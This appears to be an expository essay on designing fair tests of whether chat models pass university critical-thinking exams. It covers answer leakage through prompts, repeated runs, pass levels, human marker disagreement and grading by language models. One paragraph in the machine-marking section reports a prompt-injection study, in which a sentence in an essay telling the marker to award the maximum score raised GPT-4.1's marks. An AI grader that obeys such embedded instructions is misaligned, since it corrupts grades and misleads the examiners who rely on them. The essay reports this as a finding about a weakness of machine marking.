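A student doing the artwork task has to choose a work, interpret it and compare it with their own experience. In the engineered version, the researchers chose the painting, explained what it depicts and why that matters in a desert, and specified the feelings. They also removed the comparison. The original asks how the student's attachment differs from the one in the artwork, while the new version asks for kinship with the artist. ChatGPT still needed some skill to turn this material into 500 words of connected prose, but the high grade for significance is mostly due to the people who wrote the prompt.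 The same is partly true of coherence, because Zaphir and colleagues say that the prompt created the logical structure for the model to use.

Some added instructions can't contain part of an answer, because the researchers could have written them without seeing any of the questions. Walker and colleagues, for example, put the same short text before every mathematics question, telling ChatGPT to respond as an undergraduate in a UK university exam and to be "precise, thorough and concise". They acknowledge that this text may still have affected the marks. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), which is about automated essay scoring, warns that the results of improvised prompts can be hard to reproduce with other users or model versions. If researchers use a fixed text and publish it in full, others can at least try to reproduce the results.

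It is harder to tell how much the prompter contributed to an answer when it comes out of a conversation. Zaphir and colleagues note that a user might reach a good answer through dozens of small prompts instead of one long one. Communications of the ACM published a warning that this kind of prompting is highly prone to the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its questioner. A person who knows the right answer may unintentionally steer a model towards it when the model is only producing guesses.

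In a later study, published in 2024, Susnjak and McIntosh showed how this can happen. They gave two real exam questions, one from finance and one from computer science, to a version of GPT-4 that could process images. The finance question was about a graph of interest rates, and the model got it wrong when the researchers left out the multiple-choice options. They then asked it to explain the relevant concept, then to describe the important features of the graph, and then to answer the question again. This time it answered correctly. The same happened with the computer science question.

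The researchers attributed the improvement to "self-reflection" that brought out the model's latent reasoning. But someone had to choose which concept and which features of the graph to ask about, which takes some understanding of the problem. The researchers concede that a cheating student would need some knowledge of the subject to do the same. Also, a tester who keeps asking until the answer is right, and then stops, will always end with a right answer. A fairer test would fix the follow-up questions before anyone saw the first answer, use them after both right and wrong answers, and have someone who did not know the solution type them.

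### Separating the two shares

One way to divide the credit comes from an experiment with pictures. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target image with an image generator. Some used DALL-E 2 and others its more capable successor, DALL-E 3. People with the newer model got closer to the target, but they had also written different prompts. The researchers therefore ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, which let them split the gain in two:

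total gain = (new model, old prompts − old model, old prompts) + (new model, new prompts − new model, old prompts).

The first bracket is the part of the gain that came from the model (51%), and the second is the part that came from people adapting their prompts (49%).

Someone testing essays could use the same method by giving every version of a question to an older and a newer model. If the older model's grade improved only with the engineered version, while the newer model did equally well with the original, the newer model would not need the prompter's help. This would directly test Zaphir and colleagues' idea that prompt engineering might matter less as models improve. The method can separate how much of an improvement came from the prompt and how much from the model, but it can't show how much of the thinking in a single essay came from the prompter.

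Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, do propose a measure for a single text. They start from how surprising the text *y* is to a language model, which they calculate as *I*(*y*) = −log *p*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model would produce that text without any prompt. They then calculate *I*(*y*|*x*), the surprise that remains once the model has the human's input *x*. The human contribution is the proportion of the surprise that the input removes:

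φ = (*I*(*y*) − *I*(*y*|*x*)) / *I*(*y*).

If an essay has a surprise of 1,000 units without the prompt and 700 with it, the human contribution is 0.3. In tests, the measure fell, as it should, when the human supplied less: first a full text to polish, then a summary, then only a title. People also compared 1,500 pairs of texts with clearly different scores, and their judgements agreed with the measure in about 96% of cases.

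But this measures information rather than thought. A prompter who pastes in three paragraphs about Alice Springs could raise the human share a lot, while one who adds "the argument is circular" would barely change it, even if spotting the circularity was the whole point of the exercise.

For an exam prompt, a simpler method is to add the help one piece at a time. With the artwork task, a tester could grade the answers to four versions:

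1. The original question, with pictures of the works in the exhibition.
2. The same, with one painting already chosen.
3. The same, with facts about the student's life.
4. The same, with an explanation of what the painting means to the student.

If the grade for significance rises at the first step, ChatGPT failed the original task because it had not seen the exhibition, but if the grade rises only at the fourth, the prompter did most of the reflecting. Markers could also grade the added text on its own, as if it were a student's notes, to see how much of the final grade it would earn.

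Even with this design, a reflective task can't be answered until somebody supplies experiences to reflect on, so it is a poor way to find out what a model can do. A prompt that contains everything the candidate needs, like the passage about the mayor's free buses, works much better because the tester can use it unchanged.

The university's question calls for a different standard, based on how much help a weak student could realistically give the model, including help from other software. For example, models can now write prompts for other models. *RLPE* (2026) trained a model to do this on sets of puzzles, but found that almost all models gained less than three points on each benchmark from revising prompts they had written themselves. A student who can't tell what is missing from an answer may not get much further by asking the model to improve the prompt.

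### When the model sets its own exam

At the other extreme, Susnjak supplied almost nothing in 2022. ChatGPT wrote a difficult critical-thinking question for undergraduates in each of four subjects (machine learning, education, history and marketing) and answered each one in about 500 words. Susnjak then asked it to critique each answer, listing strengths, weaknesses and suggestions for improvement.

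Having the model write its own questions removes the suspicion that a human put the ideas into the prompt, but the model can then produce questions that suit it. The history question asked what would happen if a new discovery completely changed the understanding of "a major historical event", without naming one. ChatGPT picked the assassination of President Kennedy and described in general terms how historians would check new evidence, with no actual source to interpret. Susnjak had already used the machine-learning question in class with a different scenario, which suggests it was a standard question in the field.

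Susnjak was also the only human judge and could vouch for accuracy only in machine learning. The education answer mentioned a study by the US Department of Education and a review by a research institute, without giving their titles or dates. Susnjak treated these mentions as a sign of the answer's precision, though no education specialist had checked them.

Susnjak's argument depends mostly on ChatGPT's self-criticism. Richard Paul, whose intellectual standards Susnjak used as criteria, held that people are critical thinkers to the extent that they regularly critique their own thinking to improve it. Susnjak concluded that ChatGPT had this ability, and called its critique of the machine-learning answer "astute". But in that critique ChatGPT wrongly complained that the answer gave no specific technique for making training data representative, when the answer had named stratified sampling.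 For each of the other three subjects, ChatGPT complained in similar terms that the answer had overlooked possible challenges or drawbacks, a complaint that fits almost any 500-word essay.

A model asked for strengths and weaknesses will nearly always list some of each, so a critique alone proves little. A better test would check whether the model finds a specific error planted in an answer, and whether it invents errors in a sound answer. Susnjak also didn't ask ChatGPT to rewrite its answers, and so could not tell whether the critiques would have improved them.

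Klyshbekova and Abbott (2024), in *ChatGPT and Assessment in Higher Education*, built on Susnjak's design but added human grading. ChatGPT wrote an essay on technology in education, drew up a marking scheme and graded the essay three times, giving it 91, 93 and 88 out of 100. The researchers gave it 41. They concluded, contrary to Susnjak, that ChatGPT was not capable of critical thinking. One essay can't settle that question, but the gap of about 50 points is a good reason not to rely on a model's grades for its own work.

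Susnjak and McIntosh still relied on self-assessment for most of their 2024 study. They generated 600 exam questions with GPT-4's help and asked the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how well it could answer each. It rated itself highest in the humanities and lowest in business. These ratings are the model's estimates, since nobody marked its answers to the 600 questions.

In 2022, Susnjak suggested using subject experts and questions from past exams. But the model may have already seen past exam questions, so a researcher who wants to know what it can do needs new ones, written by people who have not seen how it performs.

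### Which prompts, and how many runs

Examiners who try out their questions on a model before using them can unknowingly affect the result of a test built from those questions. *Assessment Design in the GenAI Era* (2026) describes a teaching team that tried its draft questions on AI systems. Generic, textbook-like questions were often too easy for the systems, so the team moved towards questions built on detailed scenarios from its own module. This is sensible for an exam, but testing a model only on the questions the team kept would underestimate its ability, and testing it only on the discarded drafts would overestimate it. The safest course is to define a set of prompts in advance, such as every "evaluate" question that a department set in the past three years, and draw from it at random.

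Eggleston and Rabb (2026), in *Before Detection*, used all 21 open-ended items from the assessment of one engineering course rather than choosing among them. They left the wording unchanged, and two people labelled each item with a Bloom level before the test. This approach left the coverage uneven. Nine items called for analysis and only one for evaluation, so the study provides very little evidence of how well the models evaluate.

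Next comes the number of runs. Suppose a model answers one prompt five times, in five separate conversations, and passes every time. That sounds reassuring, or alarming, depending on who is asking. If the model fails a proportion *p* of the time, the chance of five passes in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

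(1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45.

A model that fails 45% of the time would still pass five times in a row in about one of every twenty such tests. To rule out a failure rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs 29 passes without a failure. Ruling out a rate of 5% or more takes 59 passes.

In their mathematics study, Walker and colleagues requested eight answers per question and kept the first five complete ones to limit marking. This is reasonable for a whole curriculum of questions, but five answers give only a rough idea of how reliably ChatGPT passes any one of them. Leaving out incomplete answers also makes the model look slightly better than it is, though students would presumably discard those too.

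More runs of the same prompt are no substitute for more prompts. If a tester draws *n* prompts at random and runs each one *k* times, the standard error of the average mark, which is the typical size of its error, is

√(*a*²/*n* + *b*²/(*nk*)),

where *a* is the spread (standard deviation) of the model's average marks from prompt to prompt, and *b* is the spread from run to run on the same prompt. Suppose *a* is 8 marks and *b* is 6, and the markers have time for 100 answers. Five prompts with twenty runs each give a standard error of about 3.6 marks. Twenty prompts with five runs each bring it down to about 1.9, and a hundred prompts with one run each to 1. A single run can't reveal how often the model fails a particular prompt, however, so a few repeats are still worth having.

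*Machine vs Machine* (2025) proposes automating tests of how vulnerable assignments are to AI. This would make the tests easy to run, but markers would still have to read the answers.

A university can use the same arithmetic to work out how much a student gains by picking the best of several answers. If a model passes 30% of the time, five answers give an 83% chance of at least one pass. The student still needs some critical thinking to recognise a passing answer.

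### Exam conditions and a fair comparison

Graders can mistake length for quality. The engineered Titanic prompt required an essay with a paragraph on each cause, while the other two versions set no length, so the better grade for precision may have come as much from the extra length as from the instruction to be precise. A tester can check this by asking for the same number of words in every version, though early models often missed the target. When Klyshbekova and Abbott asked for 500 words for the main part of their essay, ChatGPT wrote 287. Too much text can also be a problem. For one of Eggleston and Rabb's engineering problems, the instructor said that solving it by hand would take less time than deciphering the models' answers.

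The model should have access to the same sources as students. Eggleston and Rabb told the models not to use external sources, as in a closed-book exam. That would be unrealistic for coursework, since students can look things up and many chat models can search the web. If the model may search, the tester should record what it finds, in case that includes a published answer to the same question. If a question includes a picture, the tester can usually supply the original, now that chat models accept images. Walker and colleagues instead replaced the one diagram in their exams with a detailed description. ChatGPT handled it well, but describing a diagram involves deciding what matters in it, which can be part of the task the candidate is meant to do.

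Many current models can also reason through a problem before answering, and users can often choose how much reasoning to allow. A test should report that setting along with the model's exact version and the date. A university might try the free default and the strongest option that its students can afford. Some products also change prompts without showing the user. In the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, GPT-4 normally rewrote each prompt before it reached DALL-E 3. The researchers added a hidden instruction to prevent this but could not stop it completely. The rewriting was meant to help, but it reduced DALL-E 3's advantage over the older model by 58%.

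A model's mark is more informative when it can be compared with the marks of students who answered the same question. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues made this comparison in the Reading experiment, reported in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*. McGill (2024), in *Exams*, puts the number of fictitious students at 33. Eggleston and Rabb compared the models' speed with that of an instructor who had taught the course for 12 years, which gives little indication of how students would do.

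Student scripts are no longer a reliable human baseline. Nearly all British undergraduates now use AI for assessed work, so some unsupervised scripts will contain AI-written text. Researchers can use supervised exams, or scripts from before ChatGPT's release, as long as the same markers grade old and new answers together without knowing which is which. Zaphir and colleagues had no student answers. Their markers found that GPT-4 rarely identified what was important without being told, but nobody checked how many students would have failed the same criterion.

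## Pass-level criteria and how people apply them

Whether students would also have failed depends on the *pass level*, the lowest standard that markers accept as sufficient. It is normally 40% for undergraduates in Britain. *Operationalising critical thinking in postgraduate disciplinary writing* (Zhao, Dang and Finlayson, 2024) studies British postgraduate education courses on which work below 50% fails. A reported score of 45% therefore doesn't show whether a model passed unless the pass level is also known.

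A pass also depends on what markers compare the answer with. In *criterion-referenced* marking, they compare it with a fixed standard, so a whole class can pass. When they mark on a curve, they compare it with the other answers and pass a set share of them, such as the best 80%. A model's essay that beat 30% of a class in 2022 would have passed on that curve. If most students now hand in essays that AI has improved, the same essay might beat only 10% of the class and fail.

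According to Pollitt's *Let's stop marking exams* (2004), examiners must rank candidates and usually also attach constant standards to the ranking. Comparing chat models from different years requires a constant standard, which is hard to maintain. In a review of research on marking, Meadows and Billington describe a Californian study in which readers scored the same two essays twice, a year apart. The readers were not told about the repetition, and the organisers hid the essays in a very large batch. The essays were scored on a six-point scale, with the boundary between fail and pass falling between 3 and 4. Readers repeated their own score only 20% of the time.

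### How little a pass can require

Work can earn a low pass with very little critical thinking. In *An evaluation of ChatGPT in action* (Prynne, 2023), Karen Kenny, an academic developer at the University of Exeter, applied a sample set of British university descriptors to ChatGPT's work. For cognitive skills, the descriptor for 40–49% requires "some evidence of analysis and evaluation", but the work may be "mainly descriptive with an uncritical acceptance of information". It may also contain unsupported opinions and an argument that doesn't develop logically.

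Accepting information uncritically is close to the opposite of what the Delphi panel meant by critical thinking. Under this descriptor, a student or a model could pass an "evaluate" question by describing a theory for 1,400 words and adding a paragraph on one of its weaknesses. The claim "ChatGPT passed a critical-thinking exam" may therefore be true even if the answer contained only a little analysis.

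Lecturers' comments on student work also suggest that they look for evaluation fairly little compared with other skills. Zhao and colleagues sorted the feedback that 41 lecturers gave on 230 assignments and counted 1,424 comments on explaining, 1,019 on providing evidence and 496 on analysing, but only 253 on evaluating. The number of comments on a skill doesn't show how much it counts towards the mark, and all the students were writing in a second language, which may have led lecturers to ask for clearer explanations. Still, a high mark on such a course could easily depend more on clear explanation and good referencing than on the student's judgement.

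### When an answer passes on some criteria and fails on others

Kenny's example was a crochet pattern. ChatGPT wrote instructions for a chihuahua, and Kenny followed them and ended up with a brown ball with two ears and a small tail. Kenny then graded the pattern on four criteria:

- Knowledge and understanding: 0–25%, a fail.
- Cognitive skills: 40–49%, a pass.
- Use of research literature: 26–39%, a fail.
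- Skills for life and employment, which include structure and presentation: 60–69%, a good pass.

Kenny concluded that the work "could pass", and blamed the task and the criteria. Whether it does pass depends on how the university combines the grades. If strength on one criterion can make up for failure on another, the overall mark is a weighted average, and the work passes when

*w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*m*ₖ ≥ 40,

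where each *m* is the mark on one of the *k* criteria and each *w* is its share of the total. With equal weights, the chihuahua gets between 31.5 and 45.5, depending on where in each band the marker places it. If instead every criterion must reach 40, it fails however generous the marker is.

The desert artwork task leaves the same question open, because ChatGPT's answer to the original prompt passed on two criteria and failed on two. Zaphir and colleagues didn't need a rule for combining the grades, but a university would need one to know whether the student would pass.

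The grades for each criterion are better evidence of what a model can do than the overall grade. Chat models easily produce fluent, well-organised prose, so if the criteria reward structure and presentation, high grades for those can hide a failure in evaluation when the grades are averaged.

### One answer, two defensible marks

Even on a single criterion, a descriptor rarely settles the mark. Take a pass descriptor that requires "some insights or uses evidence", and suppose a candidate has to evaluate the mayor's claim that free buses cut car traffic. The candidate writes:

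"Bus journeys went up by 30% and car traffic fell by 4%, so the free buses clearly worked. Some people will still drive because it is more convenient. Overall the mayor is right, although more research is needed."

One marker gives this answer 44. It cites both relevant figures, which counts as using evidence, and the "or" in the criterion makes that sufficient. The remark about convenience is also a small insight into why traffic fell so little.

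Another marker gives it 34. This marker doesn't count copying two figures from the passage as using evidence, because the candidate never asks whether the buses caused the fall in traffic. The marker also objects that the point about convenience has no bearing on the mayor's claim and that "more research is needed" could end any essay.

Both markers have read the answer and the descriptor carefully, but they differ over how much counts as "some", what makes a remark an insight, and whether mentioning evidence is the same as using it. The department could rewrite the descriptor as "some relevant insights, supported by appropriate use of evidence". That would remove the "or", but the markers could still disagree about "relevant", "supported" and "appropriate".

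### Sadler's argument and the reply to it

*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) argues that the problem goes deeper than wording, because splitting a judgement into preset criteria does not capture how people judge complex work. A marker may find an essay brilliant as a whole although it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre although it does well on each. The criteria also overlap, so a muddled paragraph can lose marks under both clarity and coherence. Any list also leaves out qualities that might matter, some of which markers notice only when a particular piece of work has or lacks them.

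Few examiners writing criteria in 2021 would have thought to require that sources exist. Without that criterion, a marker who finds an invented reference in a ChatGPT essay has to deduct marks under another heading, such as accuracy or use of literature, and different markers may choose different headings and penalties.

The usual reply to Sadler is that markers learn what descriptors mean from examples. If a team reads several scripts that only just pass, marks a few more separately and then discusses the differences, they come to agree on what "some insights" means. This process is called moderation or standardisation. *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?* describes an experiment in which standardisation improved the accuracy of both new and experienced examiners of AS-level psychology, a British school exam.

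The older experiments that Brooks (2004) reviews in *Double Marking Revisited* suggest that giving examiners more guidance doesn't fully resolve their disagreements. In the early twentieth century, American researchers gave examiners sample scripts at each level of quality, and British researchers had examiners mark each criterion separately. Neither method raised agreement as much as the researchers had hoped. In 1962 Black reported sending the same English script to 19 examiners ten days after their briefing. Their marks for the essay ranged from 24% to 54%.

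An Australian study of biology essays is even stronger evidence against the reply, because its descriptor for a 0 seems almost impossible to misread. Lucas (1971) had six examiners mark the same 44 scripts from 0 to 6, with 0 reserved for candidates who didn't answer the question or whose answer was completely irrelevant. Twelve scripts got a 0 from one examiner and a 3 from another.

So Sadler seems right that words alone don't fix a standard, while examples and discussion can bring marks closer together without making them identical. Any agreement covers only the team that held the discussion, and another department may not pass the same answer. Sample scripts also help less with chat models because students wrote most of them. Weak student essays usually have visible faults, such as gaps, clumsy sentences and a thin bibliography, but a model can write polished paragraphs with almost no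 argument in them. A team that has only discussed student work won't have agreed on what mark such an answer deserves.

### How far markers agree

In 1994, Newstead and Dennis ran one of the best-known tests of university marking. According to Brooks, they asked 14 experienced psychology examiners to mark the same six undergraduate scripts. All 14 also served as external examiners, whom British universities bring in from elsewhere to check their standards. One examiner gave an essay 85, an excellent first-class mark, while another gave it 50, on the border between a lower second and a third. That was the most extreme disagreement, but Newstead wrote in Times Higher Education's *The inside story on bias, bribes and seduction* that the external examiners did not agree on marks for exam essays.

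Other researchers have used the real marks from double-marked exams, and Meadows and Billington report two such studies that reached opposite conclusions. Laming (1990) examined two years of a university exam in which pairs of markers had graded each answer blind. The correlations between the two markers, on a scale from -1 to 1, were 0.47 to 0.72 in one year and only 0.13 to 0.37 in the other. Laming concluded that marking in the worse year was too imprecise to support the degree classes awarded.

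Dracup (1997) studied marks from a psychology degree. For compulsory units, the correlations between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93, and for some optional units there was no statistically significant correlation. But when Dracup averaged each student's marks over all units, the correlation was 0.93, and the overall result for most students was probably within two percentage points of the mark they deserved.

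These findings conflict less than the conclusions suggest. A harsh mark on one essay tends to cancel out a generous mark on another, so a degree result can be reliable even if the marks for individual essays are not. If a model has written only one essay, no other marks can offset an error, so its result is about as reliable as a single mark in Laming's or Dracup's data. It may be less reliable, since markers of the Durham physics essays hardly agreed at all.

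A low correlation can also exaggerate the disagreement. If all the scripts are of similar quality, small differences between markers are enough to scramble the order. Meadows and Billington therefore also discuss the standard error of measurement, which is the typical size of the error in marks. It equals

√(1 − *r*) × *s*,

where *r* is the reliability (here, the correlation between two markers) and *s* is the standard deviation of the marks.

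Everyday double marking looks more consistent than the marking in these studies, often because the markers don't work independently. *Exploring First and Second Marker Agreement in Dissertation Assessments* explains that the second marker can ordinarily see the first marker's grade. *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement* (2024), published by SEDA, a British association for staff who develop university teaching, points out that the studies with low agreement had markers work separately. It also describes a department where marks were "effectively random" and markers were looking for quite different things, but the external examiners had noticed nothing wrong.

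Bloxham and colleagues (2016) interviewed 24 experienced British assessors in four subjects to find out which qualities they used to tell students' work apart, whatever the official criteria were. The interviews used a version of the repertory grid, a technique in which people describe how some items resemble each other and differ from the rest. The assessors chose different qualities, and where their choices overlapped, they scored the same work differently. Bloxham and colleagues concluded that discussion among markers may help but that some variation is inevitable.

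Newer figures on how closely human markers agree on university essays are hard to find. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) used 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. Each had only one agreed mark, so the paper took its figures for human agreement from Dracup and Laming. It quotes only the year in which Laming found higher agreement, which makes human markers look more consistent than Laming found them overall.

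The data on school exams are much larger and more recent. English exam boards mix answers that senior examiners have already marked into the ones each examiner marks on screen, without identifying them. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, in *Marking consistency metrics*, used about 16 million marks from 2017, nearly all from these checks, to estimate how often candidates get the "definitive" grade, meaning the grade the senior examiners' marks would give them. For whole qualifications, the probability ranged from 0.96 in one mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one combining English language and literature. The probability of getting within one grade of the definitive grade was above 0.95 in every subject.

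HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong* counts any grade other than the definitive one as wrong. By that measure, only about 20 in 100 candidates who take A-levels in English language, English literature and history get all three grades right. Rhead and colleagues warn that an essay may have more than one legitimate mark and that the boards record only one. This is a fair objection to the word "wrong", but it doesn't help a candidate whose grade depends on which legitimate mark they happen to get. Ofqual, the exam regulator, still maintained in 2025 that marking in England is generally good and comparable with marking in other countries.

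For a test with only two outcomes, pass and fail, researchers often report how often two markers agree. This can be flattering when nearly everybody passes. If each of two markers passes 90 of 100 scripts at random, they will agree on about 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the markers actually agree on 90 scripts, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, which is much less impressive than "90% agreement".

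### An answer worth 43

Suppose the pass mark is 40 and a model's answer would average 43 across a very large number of markers, a narrow pass. How likely is a single marker to pass it?

Let individual marks vary around 43 with a standard deviation of 6, in the bell-shaped pattern of a normal distribution. This is a realistic amount of error. At Manchester Metropolitan University, the marks that Corsi and colleagues collected had a standard deviation of 11.2. Combined with a correlation of 0.72 between markers, the top of Laming's better year, the formula above gives an error of 5.9. The pass line is 3 marks below the average, or half a standard deviation, so

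chance of a pass = Φ((43 − 40) / 6) = Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69,

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean.

If two markers work independently and the university averages their marks, the standard deviation falls to 6/√2, or about 4.2. The chance of a pass rises to Φ(3/4.2), or about 76%. The table also includes larger panels and an answer worth 37, which should fail.

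| Markers whose marks are averaged | Chance that an answer worth 43 passes | Chance that an answer worth 37 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 2 | 76% | 24% |
| 4 | 84% | 16% |
| 11 | 95% | 5% |

The chance of passing depends on whether the two marks are averaged. If both markers must pass the answer instead, the chance for the one worth 43 drops to 48%. The markers will disagree about whether it passes 43% of the time. Some departments have a procedure for such disagreements. According to the University of York's *How is my work marked?*, two people mark a third-year literature survey independently, and if their marks fall on opposite sides of the pass line, they must add a commentary when they agree the final mark.

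A study might have only one answer and one marker, who passes it. If the answer was equally likely beforehand to be worth 43 or 37, the pass makes it only 69% likely to be worth 43. Variation in the model's answers adds more uncertainty. If its answers to the same prompt are worth 43 on average, with a standard deviation of 6, combining this with the marker's standard deviation of 6 gives a spread of √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5, and the chance of a pass falls to 64%.

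The problem only affects marks near the pass line. Even with an error of 6, a single mark of 70 is good evidence that an answer deserves at least 40. But Klyshbekova and Abbott gave their ChatGPT essay 41, and the usual 68% range around that mark runs from 35 to 47. Where the pass mark is 40, they could not safely say whether the essay passed. Rhead and colleagues found the same pattern in school exams, where the chance of getting the definitive grade drops near each grade boundary.

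If one person marks all the essays and is consistently harsh, adding more essays will not correct the error. A marker who takes off four marks too many will give a model that deserves 43 an average of about 39, whether it writes five essays or five hundred. Researchers can account for this by comparing the model with students graded by the same marker, because the harshness then affects both sets of marks.

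If markers agree to a fair extent, the average of their marks expresses what they have in common, though some critics have doubted that averaging gets closer to the truth. Brooks recounts how Wiseman (1949) had four markers give each child's composition a quick overall mark, and welcomed their disagreements as "beams from different angles". Cox objected in 1967 that this was "merely a device for getting the same mark every time". Two years later Pilliner showed statistically that the objection holds only if markers are consistent with themselves but hardly agree with one another. However, markers can also share a mistake. If nobody on a panel of eleven checks whether the model's references exist, averaging their marks will not correct the error.

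### Comparing answers instead of marking them

In *comparative judgement*, nobody gives marks. Judges see two answers at a time and choose the better one. After many such choices by several judges, a statistical model places every answer on a single scale. In a common version, the chance that answer A beats answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*))),

where *a* and *b* are their positions on the scale. Equal answers each win half the time, and an answer that is one unit better wins about 73% of the time. The judges don't need to see every possible pair, because an answer's results against some of the others also show roughly where it stands relative to the rest.

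Comparing answers in pairs removes the problem of harsh and generous markers, since a harsh judge is equally harsh on both answers. It also needs no descriptors, so judges don't have to decide how many insights count as "some". When researchers for the English regulator compared this method with rank ordering and ordinary marking on long exam answers, all three put the answers in very similar orders, according to *Opportunities for improving quality of marking*. This suggests that judges can do without a mark scheme, but also that ordinary marking ranks essays better than its critics sometimes imply.

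Ranking scripts does not show which ones pass, which matters for the university's question. To set a pass level, researchers could include several student scripts that the department has agreed are borderline passes and see whether the model's answer ranks above them. They could also borrow the design of *How accurate are examiners' judgments of script quality?*, in which examiners said what grade each of two scripts deserved, which script was better, and how confident they were. This would show whether people who prefer a model's answer to a borderline script would also give that answer a pass.

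Comparing answers can still leave close cases unresolved. If a model's answer beat borderline scripts in 60 of 100 independent comparisons, a 95% range for its true win rate would run from about 50% to 70%, so it might be no better than they are. A win may show that the answer is good enough to pass, but judges don't have to give reasons, so the university wouldn't know whether they preferred the analysis or the prose. Separate marks for depth and coherence would record that difference.

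## Using a chat model as the marker

A test with a hundred prompts and five runs of each would produce 500 answers, and each borderline answer needs many markers. Researchers who run large tests therefore often use a *machine marker*, a chat model that grades the answers in place of a person.

Marking with a chat model saves a lot of money. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, put the price of marking 1,000 school exam papers at between $1 and $120, depending on the model. Chat models also make it practical to run studies that need more grading than a team of people could manage. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, collected 3,456 grades for answers to only 24 exam questions.

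The European Union classes AI that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk and requires human oversight when schools and universities use it to mark students, as Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*. No student's grade is at stake when researchers test a chat model, so they can more easily leave the machine's marks unchecked.

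### Setting up a machine marker

The marking model receives the exam question and the answer, along with some or all of the following:

- Instructions. Fox and colleagues used a single line, "Mark the student's answer using the mark scheme provided", and asked for a whole number. Others tell the model to explain its reasoning first, or to choose a grade band before a mark.
- Criteria. Karjus and colleagues, who worked on Estonian school essays, split the official criteria into nine and sent each essay to the model nine times, so that its judgement of the spelling could not affect its judgement of the argument.
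- A model answer. For the question about the mayor's free buses, this might say that the figures are consistent with the claim but too weak to establish it.
- Graded examples. These are real scripts with the marks that people gave them, and they show the model what a 55 looks like.

Researchers usually set the model's randomness to zero. Corsi and colleagues had three models mark 165 assignments five times each, and the degree class stayed the same for 87% to 99% of the assignments, depending on the model. Few human markers are that consistent. Because the marks vary so little, marking an answer eleven times with one model gives little more information than marking it once.

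Unlike a human marker, a chat model can be manipulated by instructions written into an answer. When Karjus and colleagues added a sentence to each of 100 essays telling the marker to award the maximum score, the scores GPT-4.1 gave rose by an average of 6.4 points out of 27. The marking prompt can include a warning to ignore such instructions, and a person who looked at the essay would probably notice them.

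### 761 psychology assignments

Corsi and colleagues tested machine marking on 761 psychology assignments that university staff had already marked for students' degrees. Of these, 133 came from Cambridge, 456 from Manchester Metropolitan University and 172 from Nottingham. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them again, without any graded examples.

The researchers wrote 27 versions of the marking prompt by combining three options for each of three features:

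- Criteria: none, a one-line description of each degree class, or the university's full criteria.
- Information about marks: none, the share of earlier assignments in each degree class, or those shares plus a warning that language models tend to bunch marks in the middle.
- Procedure: give a mark directly, judge each criterion first, or choose a degree class first.

They tried every version on a fifth of the assignments, kept the most accurate one for each model, and used it on the remaining 608.

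One of their measures of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for marks on a scale:

κ = 1 − Σ(*i* − *j*)²*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ(*i* − *j*)²*E*ᵢⱼ.

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the share of answers that got the *i*th mark on the scale from a person and the *j*th from the machine, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. Squaring the gap makes a two-step disagreement count four times as much as a one-step disagreement. Identical marks give 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

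The table shows the range across the three models.

| University | Rank correlation with human marks | Weighted kappa | Average difference from the human mark | Same degree class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.58–0.67 | 0.48–0.61 | 5.0–6.3 marks | 55–62% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.34–0.43 | 0.28–0.33 | 8.3–8.6 marks | 34–37% |
| Nottingham | 0.43–0.46 | 0.35–0.41 | 5.1–5.9 marks | 48–57% |

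At Cambridge, the chat models agreed with the human marks about as well as many pairs of human markers agree with each other. At Manchester Metropolitan, they put only about a third of the assignments in the same degree class as the human mark. Differences in the mix of grades explain only about an eighth of the gap in average error between the two universities. The rest may come from the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking. Each assignment had only one agreed mark, so nobody can tell whether the models did worse at Manchester Metropolitan or the staff there marked less consistently.

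### Marks bunched in the middle

All three models avoided high and low marks. When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the machine marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. This figure is the slope of a line that predicts machine marks from human marks:

slope = *r* × (*s*ₘ / *s*ₕ),

where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of marks, and *s*ₘ and *s*ₕ are the standard deviations of the machine marks and the human marks. Some shrinkage is normal. If a second human marker correlated with the first at 0.5 and used the same spread of marks, a 10-point difference would shrink to 5. The machines' marks shrank further because their standard deviation was only 46% to 83% of the human one.

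On average, the models' marks were close to the human marks for assignments that people had marked in the low 60s. They were 11.6 marks higher for assignments that people had marked below 50, and 11.9 lower for those at 70 or above. At that rate, an essay that staff had failed with 35 would get about 47 from the models and pass. Part of the gap may be human error, since some of the lowest human marks were presumably too low. A model that marks like this could be accurate on average and still be unsuitable for testing whether weak answers pass.

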